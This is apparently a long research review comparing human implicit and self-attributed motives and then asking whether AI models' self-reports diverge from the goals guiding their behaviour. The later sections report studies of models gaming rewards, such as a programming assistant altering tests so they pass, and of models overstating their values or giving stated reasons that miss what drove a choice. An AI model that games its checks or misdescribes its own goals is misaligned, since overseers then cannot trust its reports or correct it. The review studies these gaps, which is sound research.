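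They designed their matched questionnaire to remove this difficulty. The students wrote their stories first and answered the questionnaire later in the same two-hour session. The two correlated at .18 for power, .11 for achievement and .12 for affiliation, and only the correlation for power was statistically significant. An ordinary questionnaire did about as well, with correlations from .02 to .21 with the stories.

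Schultheiss and colleagues think it would be hard to design a procedure more likely to produce agreement, because the students could remember what they had written. The students also seem to have understood the pictures in similar ways on both tests, since pictures that drew many achievement themes in the stories also drew many "true" answers to the achievement statements, and affiliation showed the same pattern. But the students who wrote most about achievement were mostly not the ones who most often marked the achievement statements "true".

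Another result from the same study supports the doubters. The students also took the ordinary questionnaire, and for two of the motives it barely correlated with the matched questionnaire (.14 for achievement and .08 for affiliation). These correlations are about as low as those between the matched questionnaire and the stories. The ordinary affiliation scale correlated more strongly with the stories (.21) than with the matched questionnaire. If a correlation of .12 is a sign of two separate systems, then a correlation of .08 between two questionnaires should be one too, but nobody believes that the two questionnaires measure separate systems.

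In defence of the separation, the two questionnaires overlap when all their scales are considered together. About 15% of the variation in one set of scales is shared with the other, compared with 6% to 8% for each questionnaire and the stories, and only the 15% is statistically reliable. Schultheiss and colleagues suggest that the affiliation scales disagree because the matched one is mostly about feelings towards people, while the ordinary one describes actions, such as going out to meet others. This is probably right, but it means that a difference in content can bring a correlation close to zero even when both tests are self-reports. Doubters give the same explanation for the low correlations between questionnaires and stories.

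The matched questionnaire also had weaknesses. It had one statement for each theme, nobody had tested whether it predicted anything, and Winter's manual is simpler than the older ones. Thrash, Elliot and Schultheiss (2007), in *Methodological and Dispositional Predictors of Congruence*, used one of the older systems, Heckhausen's, for the achievement motive alone. They gave 203 students four achievement questionnaires, one of which had two statements for each of Heckhausen's categories. The students filled in this matched questionnaire about three months after writing their stories, so they are unlikely to have copied from memory. It correlated with the stories at .17, while the three unmatched questionnaires correlated with them at .00, .00 and .02.

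This is good evidence that content matters, although the improvement over the third questionnaire could be chance. Most of the gap is still unexplained, since a correlation of .17 means the two measures share about 3% of their variance. A 1966 study by Sherwood found much higher correlations, between .35 and .42, with questions matched to the stories. But he also worked hard to win his participants' trust and taught them achievement motivation theory in some depth, so they may have learned to describe themselves the way a coder would. Thrash and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which of these made the difference. According to Köllner and Schultheiss, other studies with matched questionnaires have not found the improvement.

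Köllner and Schultheiss, like McClelland, expected implicit and self-attributed motives to agree least for power, because wanting to control people sounds bad and those who notice the wish in themselves may not admit it. Power did come lowest in Köllner and Schultheiss's analysis, but the confidence intervals for the three motives overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. In the study with the matched questionnaire, power came highest, even though students had to say whether they would "try to control the other person(s)". Embarrassment may lower the correlation for power somewhat, but it cannot be the main reason for the gap between implicit and self-attributed motives, because the correlations are also low for achievement and affiliation, which are respectable motives.

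### Noise in the story scores

Errors of measurement make any correlation smaller. If a bathroom scale gives readings that are partly random, weight will seem less closely related to height than it is. Psychologists describe the accuracy of a test by its reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that is not random error. A perfect test has a reliability of 1. If two tests have reliabilities *r*₁ and *r*₂, the correlation between the things they measure is estimated as

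true correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(*r*₁ × *r*₂).

Questionnaires usually have a reliability of about .7 or .8. The stories are much less reliable, if reliability means that people who score high on one picture also score high on the others. In a 1972 critique, Doris Entwisle estimated that this consistency rarely exceeds .30 to .40. Dividing Spangler's correlation of .088 by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, .4 and .8, gives a corrected correlation of about .16.

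Köllner and Schultheiss made a much smaller correction because they used agreement between coders, which averaged .857, as the reliability of the stories. Coder agreement measures whether two people give the same stories the same score, not whether the writer would get a similar score with different pictures or on a different day. With a reliability of .4 instead of .857, the overall correlation of .095 would be corrected to about .17 rather than about .12.

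They did not use consistency between stories because they regard it as the wrong standard for this test. John Atkinson argued that satisfying a motive weakens it for a while, as eating reduces hunger. In his view, writing a story full of striving partly satisfies the achievement motive, so other concerns become more prominent in the next story. A strong motive would then show up often but not in every story.

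In an invented example, four people each write four stories. Two have a strong achievement motive, and their stories score 2, 0, 2, 0 and 0, 2, 0, 2. The other two have a weak motive, and theirs score 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 1. The average correlation between one story and another is about −.2, so by the usual standard the test is worthless. But the totals are 4, 4, 2 and 2, which correctly rank the two people with the strong motive above the two with the weak one.

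Atkinson and two colleagues made the same point with computer simulations in 1977. In 2014 Jonas Lang published a statistical model of the exercise that lets motives rise and subside from story to story, as a solution to what he called its internal consistency paradox. These arguments show that a good test can have low consistency, but not that this test is good, because a bad test would have low consistency too. Stability over time is a better check, and Schultheiss and colleagues call it substantial for both kinds of measure.

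Whichever side is right about reliability, unreliable story scores cannot fully explain the low correlation between the two tests. If there were only one achievement motive and the tests disagreed only because of random error, their true correlation would be 1. With an observed correlation of .088 and a questionnaire reliability of .8, the formula would then give the stories a reliability of about .01. The highest correlation a test can have with anything is the square root of its reliability, which for the stories would be about .1. Yet story scores correlated with effort at about .3 in Brunstein and Hoyer's small experiment, and they predicted behaviour on average across the studies that Spangler pooled.

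The argument covers only random error. A story score could also reflect a stable trait unrelated to the motive, such as a lively imagination, and the formula does not correct for that.

### People whose two scores match

Even if the average correlation is near zero, some people may know their implicit motives quite well while others have them badly wrong. Thrash and Elliot tested this with 167 students, using stories and the ordinary achievement questionnaire. They also measured self-determination, which is how far people feel that they choose what they do. The overall correlation between the stories and the questionnaire was .22, high for this kind of study. It was −.07 among the third of students lowest in self-determination, .25 in the middle third, and .40 in the top third. With a correlation of .40, about 63% of people fall on the same side of the average on both tests.

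One explanation for a link between implicit and self-attributed motives is that self-determined people consider what they enjoy when deciding what to value, while others take their values from the people around them. This adaptation of McClelland's theory keeps the two kinds of motive, but in some people the self-attributed one grows partly out of the implicit one.

The pattern did not hold for fear of failure, which Thrash and Elliot measured by counting themes of a hostile or threatening world in the stories. Students high in self-determination tended to describe themselves as having little fear of failure, regardless of their stories. Thrash and Elliot suggest that such people may notice the fear and reject it as part of themselves. A simpler possibility is that people who feel in charge of their lives like to say they are not afraid. In that case, a person can be accurate about one motive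 but not another, and a high score for self-determination does not make a person's reports trustworthy in general.

In the 2007 study, Thrash and colleagues also found higher agreement among people who are sensitive to bodily states such as tension and hunger, who care less about adjusting their behaviour to what others expect, or who like to be consistent. A general habit of thinking about oneself made no difference. This fits Schultheiss's view that implicit motives work through experience rather than words. On that view, people would learn about such a motive by noticing a feeling of readiness and energy, and reflection alone would not help much.

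Thrash and colleagues also picked out the 29 students who were on the favourable side of the average for all three traits. Among them, scores from the stories correlated at .46 with a combined score from the four questionnaires. The correlation was −.30 among the 33 students on the unfavourable side for all three, which could be chance, and .05 among the remaining 141. The contrast is striking, but 29 people are so few that, by a rough calculation, the true correlation for that group could be anywhere from about .1 to .7. The effects of the three traits were predicted in advance, but the groups were formed in the same data that had just shown those effects, and correlations found this way usually shrink in a new sample.

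These results count against the claim that the two scores are unrelated, since the relation seems to depend on the kind of person. They are easier to reconcile with McClelland's theory, because two of the three traits concern how well people notice their implicit motives and how much they take their values from others. Thrash and colleagues think his theory needs only a minor change.

It is less clear whether a match lasts. Even if two scores are unrelated, many people will get similar scores on both by chance. Schultheiss and colleagues raise the possibility that someone who matches this time will not match next time, in which case a match would not be a sign of insight. They think this unlikely because both scores are fairly stable, but they did not test it directly. In their data, students whose stories agreed with the matched questionnaire on one motive tended to show agreement on the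 others too, as one would expect if some people know themselves better than others do. The researchers did not find this pattern when they compared the stories with the ordinary questionnaire.

Köllner and Schultheiss found no relation between the average age of a sample and the size of the correlation between implicit and self-attributed motives. This is weak evidence against the idea that people gain insight into their motives with experience, because most of the samples were students. They also found lower correlations in samples with more women, which nobody had predicted, and they hesitate to interpret this until others replicate it.

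According to Schultheiss and colleagues, several studies link a close match between implicit and self-attributed motives to emotional well-being and satisfaction with life, and a poor match to low mood and to physical symptoms with a psychological cause. One of these studies was of young men in Zambia, so the finding is not confined to American and German students. Brunstein, Schultheiss and Grässmann found that progress towards a goal was satisfying only if the goal suited people's implicit motives, which would be hard to explain if the stories were mostly noise. However, *Three Types of Motive Congruence*, a thesis from the College of William & Mary, lists the inconsistent relation between matching motives and well-being as one of the puzzles in this field.

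### What the stories add

Many psychologists distrust any test that asks people to respond freely to an ambiguous picture. In 2000 Scott Lilienfeld, James Wood and Howard Garb published an influential review of such projective tests, covering inkblots, picture stories and drawings of people. They concluded that research supported only a few of the scores that psychologists derive from them. They worried mainly about clinicians, who often interpret a patient's stories by intuition, without a scoring system.

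This criticism applies less to motive research, where coders follow manuals based on arousal experiments. Lilienfeld and his colleagues found modest support for the achievement score, one of the better ones. But they also asked whether a projective test predicts anything that a quicker test does not. That is a fair question about the picture-story exercise, which takes far longer than a questionnaire.

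The low overlap helps here. Suppose, in an invented example, that story scores and questionnaire scores each correlate at .20 with how well people do in a job, and at .10 with each other. Each test alone accounts for 4% of the differences in performance. Using the standard formula for two predictors, the tests together account for

(.20² + .20² − 2 × .20 × .20 × .10) ÷ (1 − .10²) ≈ .073,

or about 7%. The stories nearly double what an employer could predict.

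However, a single motive could produce the same numbers. If each test correlated at .32 with that motive, and the motive correlated at .63 with performance, all three correlations in the example would come out as given. Two imprecise tests of one motive can predict performance better together than either does alone, just as two poor thermometers can together give a better estimate of one temperature. So the stories can be useful even if the two-systems theory is wrong.

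Thrash and Elliot found a case where the story test and the questionnaire predicted much the same goals. Before an exam, students rated how much they wanted to master the material, to do better than others, and to avoid doing worse than others. Students who scored high for fear of failure on either test tended to want to do better than others and to avoid doing worse. The story score correlated with these two goals at .19 and .17, and the questionnaire score at .33 and .34.

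The algebra for a single motive fits these figures well. The story score's correlation with the first goal times the questionnaire's correlation with the second is .065, nearly equal to the .056 from the opposite pairing. For the achievement motive, the same calculation with the goals of mastery and doing better than others gives .024 and .004, a difference that chance could easily produce with 167 students. Thrash and Elliot fitted a full statistical model with one underlying need for achievement and one underlying fear of failure, and it described the data well. Their model covers only what the two tests share, so they do not conclude that there is only one kind of motive.

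Supporters of the two-systems theory can reasonably reply that all of the goals were ratings students gave when asked, which is the kind of answer the theory says self-attributed motives should predict. The questionnaire did predict them better than the stories did. Because the outcomes were all of one kind, the study could not have separated two motives even if they exist. But McClelland and his colleagues assigned goals to self-attributed motives alone, so it counts somewhat against their view that the stories predicted goals at all.

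The stories have a clearer role in *Matches between assigned goal-types and both implicit and explicit motive dispositions*, an experiment with assigned goals. The researchers first measured participants' achievement and affiliation motives with both stories and a questionnaire. They then randomly told participants to set themselves either relationship goals or competence goals for the semester, to test whether goals that suited a person's motives would feel more like their own. Of the four predictions, apparently one for each motive on each test, three received good support and the evidence for the fourth was only suggestive, so at least one of the three must have involved the stories. Because the type of goal was assigned at random, the results can't be explained by people choosing goals they already liked. But how far a goal feels like one's own is again a self-report, and here too both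 kinds of motive mattered for it.

### Who did the studies

Much of the evidence for two systems comes from a small group of researchers who know each other's work well. Schultheiss wrote the matched questionnaire study with his students and the 2014 analysis with Köllner. He drew up the starting list of 45 papers for the analysis, and his laboratory supplied three unpublished samples.

The finding of low overlap does not depend on this group. Schultheiss or Brunstein helped report 12 of the 56 samples in the analysis, covering about 1,470 of the 6,151 people, and McClelland helped report at least four more. By a rough calculation from the published table, the average correlation is about .06 in the samples from Schultheiss and Brunstein and about .11 in everyone else's, or .08 without one very high result from Sinha and Prasad. The group with a stake in independence reports slightly less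 overlap, but other researchers also find very little.

The claim that the two scores predict different things has narrower support. Monica Biernat, Barbara Woike and others have published results that support it, and Spangler's review covered work by many people. But the experiments that separated effort from choice are by Brunstein and various co-authors, and each had only about 90 students. If a large study by researchers outside this group failed to find the same crossed pattern, the theory would lose its best experimental support, even if the two scores still hardly correlated.

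## The case that AI systems' reports and goals will come apart

McClelland argued that the motives inferred from people's stories differ from those they report on questionnaires because people learn the first from what they enjoy and the second from what others teach them to value. Developers similarly train an AI assistant to describe itself in certain ways and also reward it for completing tasks. If nothing in the training keeps the two consistent, the goals it reports may differ from the ones that guide its behavior.

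No published work appears to apply McClelland's theory to AI systems in this way, so the comparison is an inference. But researchers have studied several steps in the argument, and most have found some gap between how models describe themselves and how they behave.

### Two kinds of training

When a model answers a question about its goals during post-training, a rater can judge whether the answer is polite and sensible, but the rater has no record of how the model behaved in thousands of other conversations. A false answer that reads as well as a true one gets the same score. This kind of training therefore favours whatever a good assistant would say about itself.

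Post-training changes how models describe themselves. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to six models trained only to predict text and to their post-trained versions. The post-trained versions described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less anxious. Their answers to repeated questions also varied less, by 40% on a general personality questionnaire and 45% on one about self-control.

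Task rewards don't depend on how a system describes its goals. Developers commonly base the reward on the quality or amount of work a system has done by the end of a task, according to *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026). Such a reward can miss conditions that the user cares about. If a programming assistant has to make a program pass its tests without altering them, but the reward depends only on whether the tests pass, then altering the tests earns the full reward. For the paper, researchers built training tasks that a system could complete properly but in which a forbidden shortcut also earned reward. These shortcuts could become frequent even when only a minority of the training tasks rewarded them. Because the researchers created this conflict deliberately, the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary training has the same effect.

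Models also show leanings in tasks where nobody has mentioned values. Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, gave 30 everyday tasks to six models and 100 Americans. Three-quarters of the people chose a farmers' market fruit basket that cost 11% more than a chain store's, but most of the models rarely did. The models differed from one another in 27 of the tasks, often between versions from the same company. The researchers did not ask the models to describe their values, so the study cannot measure a gap between what models say and what they do, but it suggests that models have leanings a user would not learn about from a list of their principles.

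The last step in the argument is that nothing ties the two kinds of training together. Three groups of researchers have suggested something like this as an interpretation of their results. Han and colleagues think that current post-training makes self-descriptions more plausible without grounding them in regular behaviour. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, suggests that training may reward models for expressing generous values but not for acting on them. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, suggests that post-training teaches models to present themselves coherently as helpful assistants without constraining that presentation to match what they do. Testing this interpretation would require training two copies of a model that differ only in whether the reward depends on the match between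 self-description and conduct.

Even if all the steps hold, it follows only that reports and conduct can differ. They should actually differ where the two kinds of training favour different behaviour. If raters like the claim "I try to be helpful" and task rewards also favour being helpful, the claim will be true, though nobody checked it. A mismatch is more likely with flattery or cutting corners, which can earn rewards but which no developer would want an assistant to list among its aims. The human theory also implies agreement in some cases. For example, a girl who enjoys hard problems and whose family values such challenges should score high on both tests. Both kinds of training also adjust the same network, so each may affect the other. This is the main reason to expect reports and conduct to agree.

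### From people to models

In the comparison table, an asterisk marks each cell that is only inferred from the human case. The other cells are based on published work.

| | Implicit motive in people | Operative goal in a model | Self-attributed motive in people | Goal report by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Early pleasure in certain experiences | Rewards for completed tasks | What family, friends and teachers value | Post-training on how to answer |
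| Incentive | Enjoyment of the activity | Whatever earned reward in similar tasks | Other people's expectations | The approval of whoever reads the answer* |
| Measure | Themes in invented stories | Choices in specific situations | Questionnaires | Questionnaires and direct questions |
| Outcome | Effort, and careers over many years | Conduct in long tasks with few instructions* | Decisions and stated judgments | Other statements about itself* |

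Most of the cells with asterisks are in the bottom row, which the two-systems theory depends on. Most studies of models do not test whether goal reports and operative goals predict different behaviour.

The row for measures also obscures a difference in method. Research on people uses stories, a questionnaire and some later behaviour. Most research on models uses only a questionnaire and behaviour, and treats the behaviour as the indirect measure. A low correlation between the two is therefore closer to evidence that a questionnaire predicts behaviour badly, which happens with people too, than to evidence that two tests of motives give different results.

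The word "implicit" also means less when researchers apply it to models. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), which compares people's and models' attitudes to a variety of Dutch, points out that psychologists usually use the word for automatic rather than controlled mental processes. Researchers who study models use it for anything they find out without asking directly. Calling a model's attitude implicit therefore means only that researchers found it with an indirect test, and the label is not evidence of a second system.

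### Personality questionnaires

Han and colleagues then tested whether models' answers to personality questionnaires predict their behaviour. They gave twelve post-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tasks borrowed from psychology that measure risk-taking, social bias, honesty and conformity. In the conformity task, a model answered a moral dilemma and then got the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion attached, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. For each pairing of a trait and a task, they took a prediction from research on people, such as that agreeable people conform more.

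Only about 24% of the pairings showed a statistically significant relation. Of those, 52% went in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The larger models did somewhat better. One, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, matched the human direction in 82% of cases, reliably better than chance.

The researchers also told models to adopt an agreeable personality. They could easily tell from a model's questionnaire answers whether it had received the instruction, but they could tell almost nothing from its behavior in the conformity task. Similarly, telling models to be self-controlled changed how they described themselves but not how many risks they took in a card game. These results fit the idea that a model's self-description is easier to change than its conduct.

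However, the test assumes that traits work in models as they do in people. If a model calls itself agreeable but does not give in to the user, its self-description may be false, or agreeableness in models may not involve giving in. Critics of the research on people raise a similar objection when people's questionnaire answers do not match their stories.

Contreras dealt with this problem by writing questions about things chatbots actually do, such as adding needless disclaimers or refusing ambiguous requests. He asked 25 models 300 of these questions, 30 times each. He then collected 2,500 of the models' replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample. Across five traits, the models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at .09 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −.07 to .18. The human ratings correlated at .51 with ratings by other AI models, so they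 were not just noise.

The result for caution is the hardest to explain away, because people agreed more reliably about which models were cautious than about any other trait, yet the models' own descriptions correlated with those ratings at −.14. Wordiness had the only sizable correlation, at .40, but the models' self-descriptions hardly predicted how many words they wrote. Contreras suggests that post-training may attach more value to caution, so models describe themselves as careful regardless of how careful they are. With only 25 models, the estimate for any single trait is rough, but the low average correlation is hard to attribute to the use of questions designed for people.

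### Altruism in 24 models

Andric tested altruism in 24 models from nine companies, using a word-sorting test, a set of choices and a questionnaire. It is one of the few studies of AI models to use three measures, as research on people does.

In the sorting test, models labelled words such as "generous" and "greedy" as either self-interest or other-interest. The score was the share of positive words labelled other-interest, plus the share of negative words labelled self-interest, minus 1. A model that sorted every word in the altruistic direction would get 1, and the average was .87. For the choices, each model advised a friend in 17 situations, such as whether to relax on a free Saturday or help a neighbour move. It had to pick one of two options, and picked the altruistic one 65.6% of the time on average. On the questionnaire, the models rated themselves 5.65 out of 7, which Andric converted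 to a percentage:

(5.65 − 1) ÷ (7 − 1) = 77.5%.

Andric concludes that the models overstated their altruism by about 12 percentage points, and that 18 of the 24 did so by more than 5 points. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, scoring 89% on the questionnaire and 56% in its choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81% on the questionnaire and 85% in its choices.

Converting the ratings into percentages is the weak point. A model that rates itself 5.65 on a seven-point scale is not predicting that it will choose the generous option 77.5% of the time, and a different set of situations would have given a different percentage of generous choices. Andric also acknowledges that the choices were advice to a friend, so a model could describe itself as generous and consistently recommend that other people look after themselves without contradicting itself.

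Correlations avoid the problem of scales because they depend only on whether models that claim more also do more. They were .36 between questionnaire and choices, .22 between word-sorting and choices, and .34 between word-sorting and questionnaire. None was statistically significant, but with 24 models the true correlation between questionnaire and choices could be anywhere from −.04 to .66. There may therefore be no relation between what models claim and what they choose, or a fairly strong one. In an earlier trial with eight models, the correlation between word-sorting and choices was −.63, so small samples of models evidently give very unstable results.

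The word-sorting test is a poor counterpart to the picture stories. Similar tests for people rely on reaction times, which language models do not have in any comparable sense. Sorting "generous" under other-interest mainly requires knowing what the word means, and 42% of the models scored above .9. Andric describes the scores as measuring explicit associations between meanings, not unconscious attitudes.

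### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists have long distinguished stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which observers infer from their choices. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied the distinction to models. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and rephrased each in ten ways to find out how often a model endorsed a principle. They then described specific situations and counted how often its choices followed the same principle. The deviation is the difference between the two proportions:

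deviation = |share of choices that follow the principle − share of general answers that endorse it|.

A model that endorsed a principle in all ten versions of the question but followed it in six situations out of ten would have a deviation of .40. The average deviation was .371 for GPT-4.1 and .355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The formula ignores direction, so a model that endorsed a principle six times out of ten and always followed it would also get .40.

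Some of the deviations are not really contradictions. GPT-4.1 agreed that one life may be sacrificed for five, and chose to swerve a car into one person to save five. When swerving would hit two people, it chose not to, which Gu and colleagues counted as a deviation. But someone can accept one death to save five and refuse to accept two. In another case, the model was first asked whether models should avoid gender stereotypes, then had to fill in "he" or "she" for a nurse and an engineer, with no neutral option.

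A case about dating is more convincing. GPT-4.1, answering as an attractive man named Peter, chose a very attractive woman over one with a higher income. Answering as Kate, who differed from Peter only in gender, it chose the man with the higher income. When the researchers asked for a reason, the model talked about compatibility and did not mention gender. This is closer to the split between operative goals and goal reports, because the stated reason left out something that influenced the choice.

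### The reason a model gives

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested stated reasons more systematically. They had models choose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and adherence (how well patients keep taking the drug). The model gave its choice and named the attribute that mattered most. They used four families of models in two settings each, and repeated the exercise with public policies and software.

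They then worked out from a model's choices what it was giving weight to. Let *d* be how many levels better option A is than option B on an attribute, which runs from −2 to 2, and let *p* be the probability that the model chooses A. They fitted

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = b₀ + b₁*d*₁ + b₂*d*₂ + b₃*d*₃ + b₄*d*₄

to the choices on 400 problems per theme, and tested it on 100 new ones. The weights b₁ to b₄ show how much each attribute counts, and each product, such as b₁*d*₁, is that attribute's contribution to a particular choice.

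In an invented example, a model's weights are 1.4 for efficacy, 1.0 for safety, 0.6 for durability and 0.5 for adherence, and b₀ is zero. Drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on durability, drug B is two levels better on safety, and they tie on adherence. Efficacy contributes 1.4, durability 1.2 and safety −2.0, which add up to 0.6, so the model should choose A about 65% of the time. When it chooses A, efficacy contributed most to that choice. If the model names durability as its main reason, the researchers count a mismatch, even though efficacy and durability contributed almost equally.

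The fitted formula predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on new problems, but the attribute a model named as its reason matched the one with the largest calculated contribution only 61.0% of the time. Naming attributes at random would match about a quarter of the time, so the models' reasons were much more accurate than chance. Mismatches were more common when the two largest contributions were close together, occurring in 42% of the quarter of cases where they were closest and 11% of the quarter where they were furthest apart.

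When the formula and the model pointed to different attributes, Freedman and Toni tested which mattered more by removing one attribute from the problem and asking the model again. Across 314 such cases, removing the formula's attribute changed the model's choice 59% of the time, and removing the one the model had named changed it 36% of the time. The formula was therefore the better guide to what affected the choice, although the stated reason often mattered too.

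This is probably the best evidence that models' reports miss part of what steers them, but it is not clearly evidence for two learning histories. The model gave its reason in the same line as its choice, so a polished self-image had little chance to distort the report. The model may have no good way to find out what influenced its choice, and if so, its reports would be incomplete even if developers rewarded honest self-description.

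### Promises that models mostly keep

Gaps look much smaller when researchers ask about a clear rule. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), AI agents built on three models expressed strong or absolute commitment to complying every time they were asked. When put under pressure, they failed to comply in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. *Lumen-bench* (2026) reports that the words and actions of models that can operate other software disagreed in an average of 8.57% of the cases in which the models took a substantive action, ranging from about 3% in Spanish to 16% in Mandarin. It cautions that the data do not prove that words and actions come from independent mechanisms.

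These figures are consistent with the low correlations because they measure something else. An agent that always promises to comply, and does so 95% of the time, is usually telling the truth. But because it makes the same promise before every run, the promise cannot correlate with its behavior or help predict which runs will go wrong.

The two-histories argument can also explain the small gaps, because developers train models both to follow clear rules and to promise that they will. If the argument is right, the gaps should be larger where living up to a good self-description would earn a model less reward. Neither study tested such cases.

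### How the question is put

People's questionnaire answers might not match the stories they tell partly because the two tests cover different things. In models, the form of the question makes a large difference, perhaps enough to account for much of the gap between what they report and what they choose. In a trial run, Andric offered models three options in each situation. Every model chose the balanced option every time, and differences between models appeared only after he removed it. Gu and colleagues excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet from their analysis because it declined to take a side on 84% of the general questions, even though it did make choices in specific situations.

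Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested the effect directly in 24 models, using sixteen values such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They got each model's stated ranking by asking it which value in each of many pairs mattered more, and its revealed ranking by giving it 3,000 dilemmas in which the values conflicted. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

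| Options when stating values | Options in the dilemmas | Match between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must pick one | Must pick one | Varied widely between models |
| May also answer "equal" or "depends" | Must pick one | Much closer; for one large Llama model, from about .2 to about .7 |
| May also answer "equal" or "depends" | May also answer "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

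The middle row improves because only a model's stronger preferences count when it can decline to choose. A model may strongly prefer truthfulness to creativity but have no preference between privacy and respect. If it has to choose between those two anyway, its choice may depend on something trivial, such as which value came first in the question, and these arbitrary choices blur the ranking. The bottom row collapses because many models also declined to choose in most of the dilemmas, which left too few choices to produce a reliable ranking.

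The middle set-up is the most like ordinary use, though none of the three gives the true size of the gap. An assistant can say "it depends" when asked about its values in general, but in the middle of a job it usually has to act. Stated and revealed values matched best in this set-up, and among the 16 models with a published capability score, the match was closer in the more capable ones. This is a real problem for the argument that reports and goals will diverge. Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before the dilemmas. This did not reliably bring the models' choices into line with their rankings, and the Claude models' choices consistently moved further away.

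In people, Schultheiss and colleagues' matched questionnaire closed much less of the gap. The comparison is imperfect because they changed the content of the questions, while Mahajan and colleagues changed the available answers. Freedman and Toni came closer to matching content by asking for both a choice and the reason for it, and the two still often disagreed.

Some of the evidence on models has the same weakness as the evidence on people, because different measures of the same thing can disagree. Schultheiss and colleagues found that two questionnaires about the same motive barely correlated with each other. Contreras asked models about a trait with plain statements and again with short scenarios, and the two sets of answers ranked the models in unrelated orders (a correlation of −.07). Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, inferred models' values from short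 answers to dilemmas and from the order of the arguments in longer answers, and the two correlated weakly. Values inferred from long answers with five arguments also did not agree well with those from answers with ten or twenty. Post-training made the answers only modestly more consistent.

If a model's answers when asked about itself in two ways disagree as much as its reports and actions do, talk of a split between stated and operative goals is misleading. The two-histories argument predicts that a model's self-description and its conduct will each be stable but will differ from each other. Some of these results look more like many habits, each tied to a particular kind of prompt.

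### Changing the model instead of the question

Any two prompts differ in wording, so comparing answers alone cannot fully show whether a gap between a model's reports and its actions is real or an effect of the question. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal calculations while it is working. They could add the same pattern, at the same strength, while a model filled in a questionnaire and while it played a game in which going further brings more reward and more risk of losing it.

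Patterns made from descriptions of people, such as someone who seeks thrills, changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 comparisons and the play in none of 40. Patterns made from the model's own decisions in the games changed the play in all 16 comparisons but had only weak and inconsistent effects on the questionnaire answers. Patterns made from direct instructions to take risks changed both, but most of their effect on play came from surface cues, such as words about larger quantities. By combining two patterns, the researchers could make a model describe itself as cautious while it played boldly, or the reverse.

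Brunstein and Hoyer found the same crossed pattern in students, whose story scores predicted effort and whose questionnaire scores predicted choice. The result is also good evidence that the gap is not merely a product of the questions, since the same change inside the model affected one kind of output and not the other. But it shows only that researchers can make reports and conduct diverge, not that training already has. The four models were also small, with seven or eight billion parameters.

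The study also supports the view that a model has many separate habits. Patterns made from a model's choices in one game kept only about 7% of their effect in the other game, although both games are about risk. If the model had a single operative goal such as "take chances", a pattern that strengthened that goal should have worked in both.

### A system that learns from text

The most basic objection is that a language model is the wrong kind of thing to have implicit motives. Researchers link these motives to emotion and the body, but a language model has no separate emotional system. The same network produces both its choices and its answers about itself, and it learns nearly everything through text.

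This removes much of the analogy. The theory holds that people's implicit motives are hard to put into words because people learned them without words. A language model learns language first, and developers add rewards afterwards, so there is no similar reason to expect its goals to be hard to put into words. Schultheiss's version, in which implicit motives respond to direct experience such as a smile, also lacks a basis here, because a language model only reads about the smile. And there is no evidence that a reward in training involves anything like enjoyment.

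Models' reports may also come from the text they learn from. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models how motivated they were to do various tasks. One model, asked to count to a billion, described itself as "Not motivated due to the repetitive and time-intensive nature" of the task. A bored person would say much the same, and the models' training text is full of such statements. The paper concludes that the models' reports draw on human-like concepts of effort, difficulty and value. Some critics go further and doubt that such reports are about the particular model at all.

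The part of the argument about training still holds for AI systems, because it doesn't depend on emotions. It requires only two scoring procedures that judge different outputs, with nothing that compares them. In people, the two learning histories are thought to produce two separate systems, whereas in a model they act on a single network. Kocielnik and colleagues show that a single network can still keep reports and behavior largely separate. The patterns that changed their models' reports were nearly at right angles to those that changed the models' behavior, so the researchers could remove either kind and leave the other with almost all of its effect. Any gap between a model's reports and its behavior should therefore depend on how its developers trained it, and may be large for one topic and absent for another.

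This makes the argument easier to test in models than in people, whose childhoods can't be repeated. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* also trained systems with feedback on whether they had stayed within their permissions, and the restraint they learned carried over to new tasks and wordings. Researchers could ask such a system about its goals before and after the training. If its behaviour changed but its description of its goals stayed the same, that would be much more direct evidence for the two-histories argument than any correlation between questionnaires and behaviour.

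## The case that an AI system's reports and actions share one source

The two-histories argument assumes that training can shape what a model says about itself separately from what it does. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think training gives a model a character to play, and that the character's statements about itself and its actions both depend on what kind of character it is. If so, whatever changes one should usually change the other, which makes the assumption less likely to hold.

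### One character out of many

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out this view fully in *The Persona Selection Model*, though they claim no originality and trace versions of it back to 2022. They begin by arguing that a model cannot predict text well without learning about the people in it. In one of their examples, a Claude model with no post-training wrote a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, and David, who secretly wants the same job, gives her a lukewarm one. To write this, a model needs some representation of what David wants and how such a person would act. Its training text contains a vast number of characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots.

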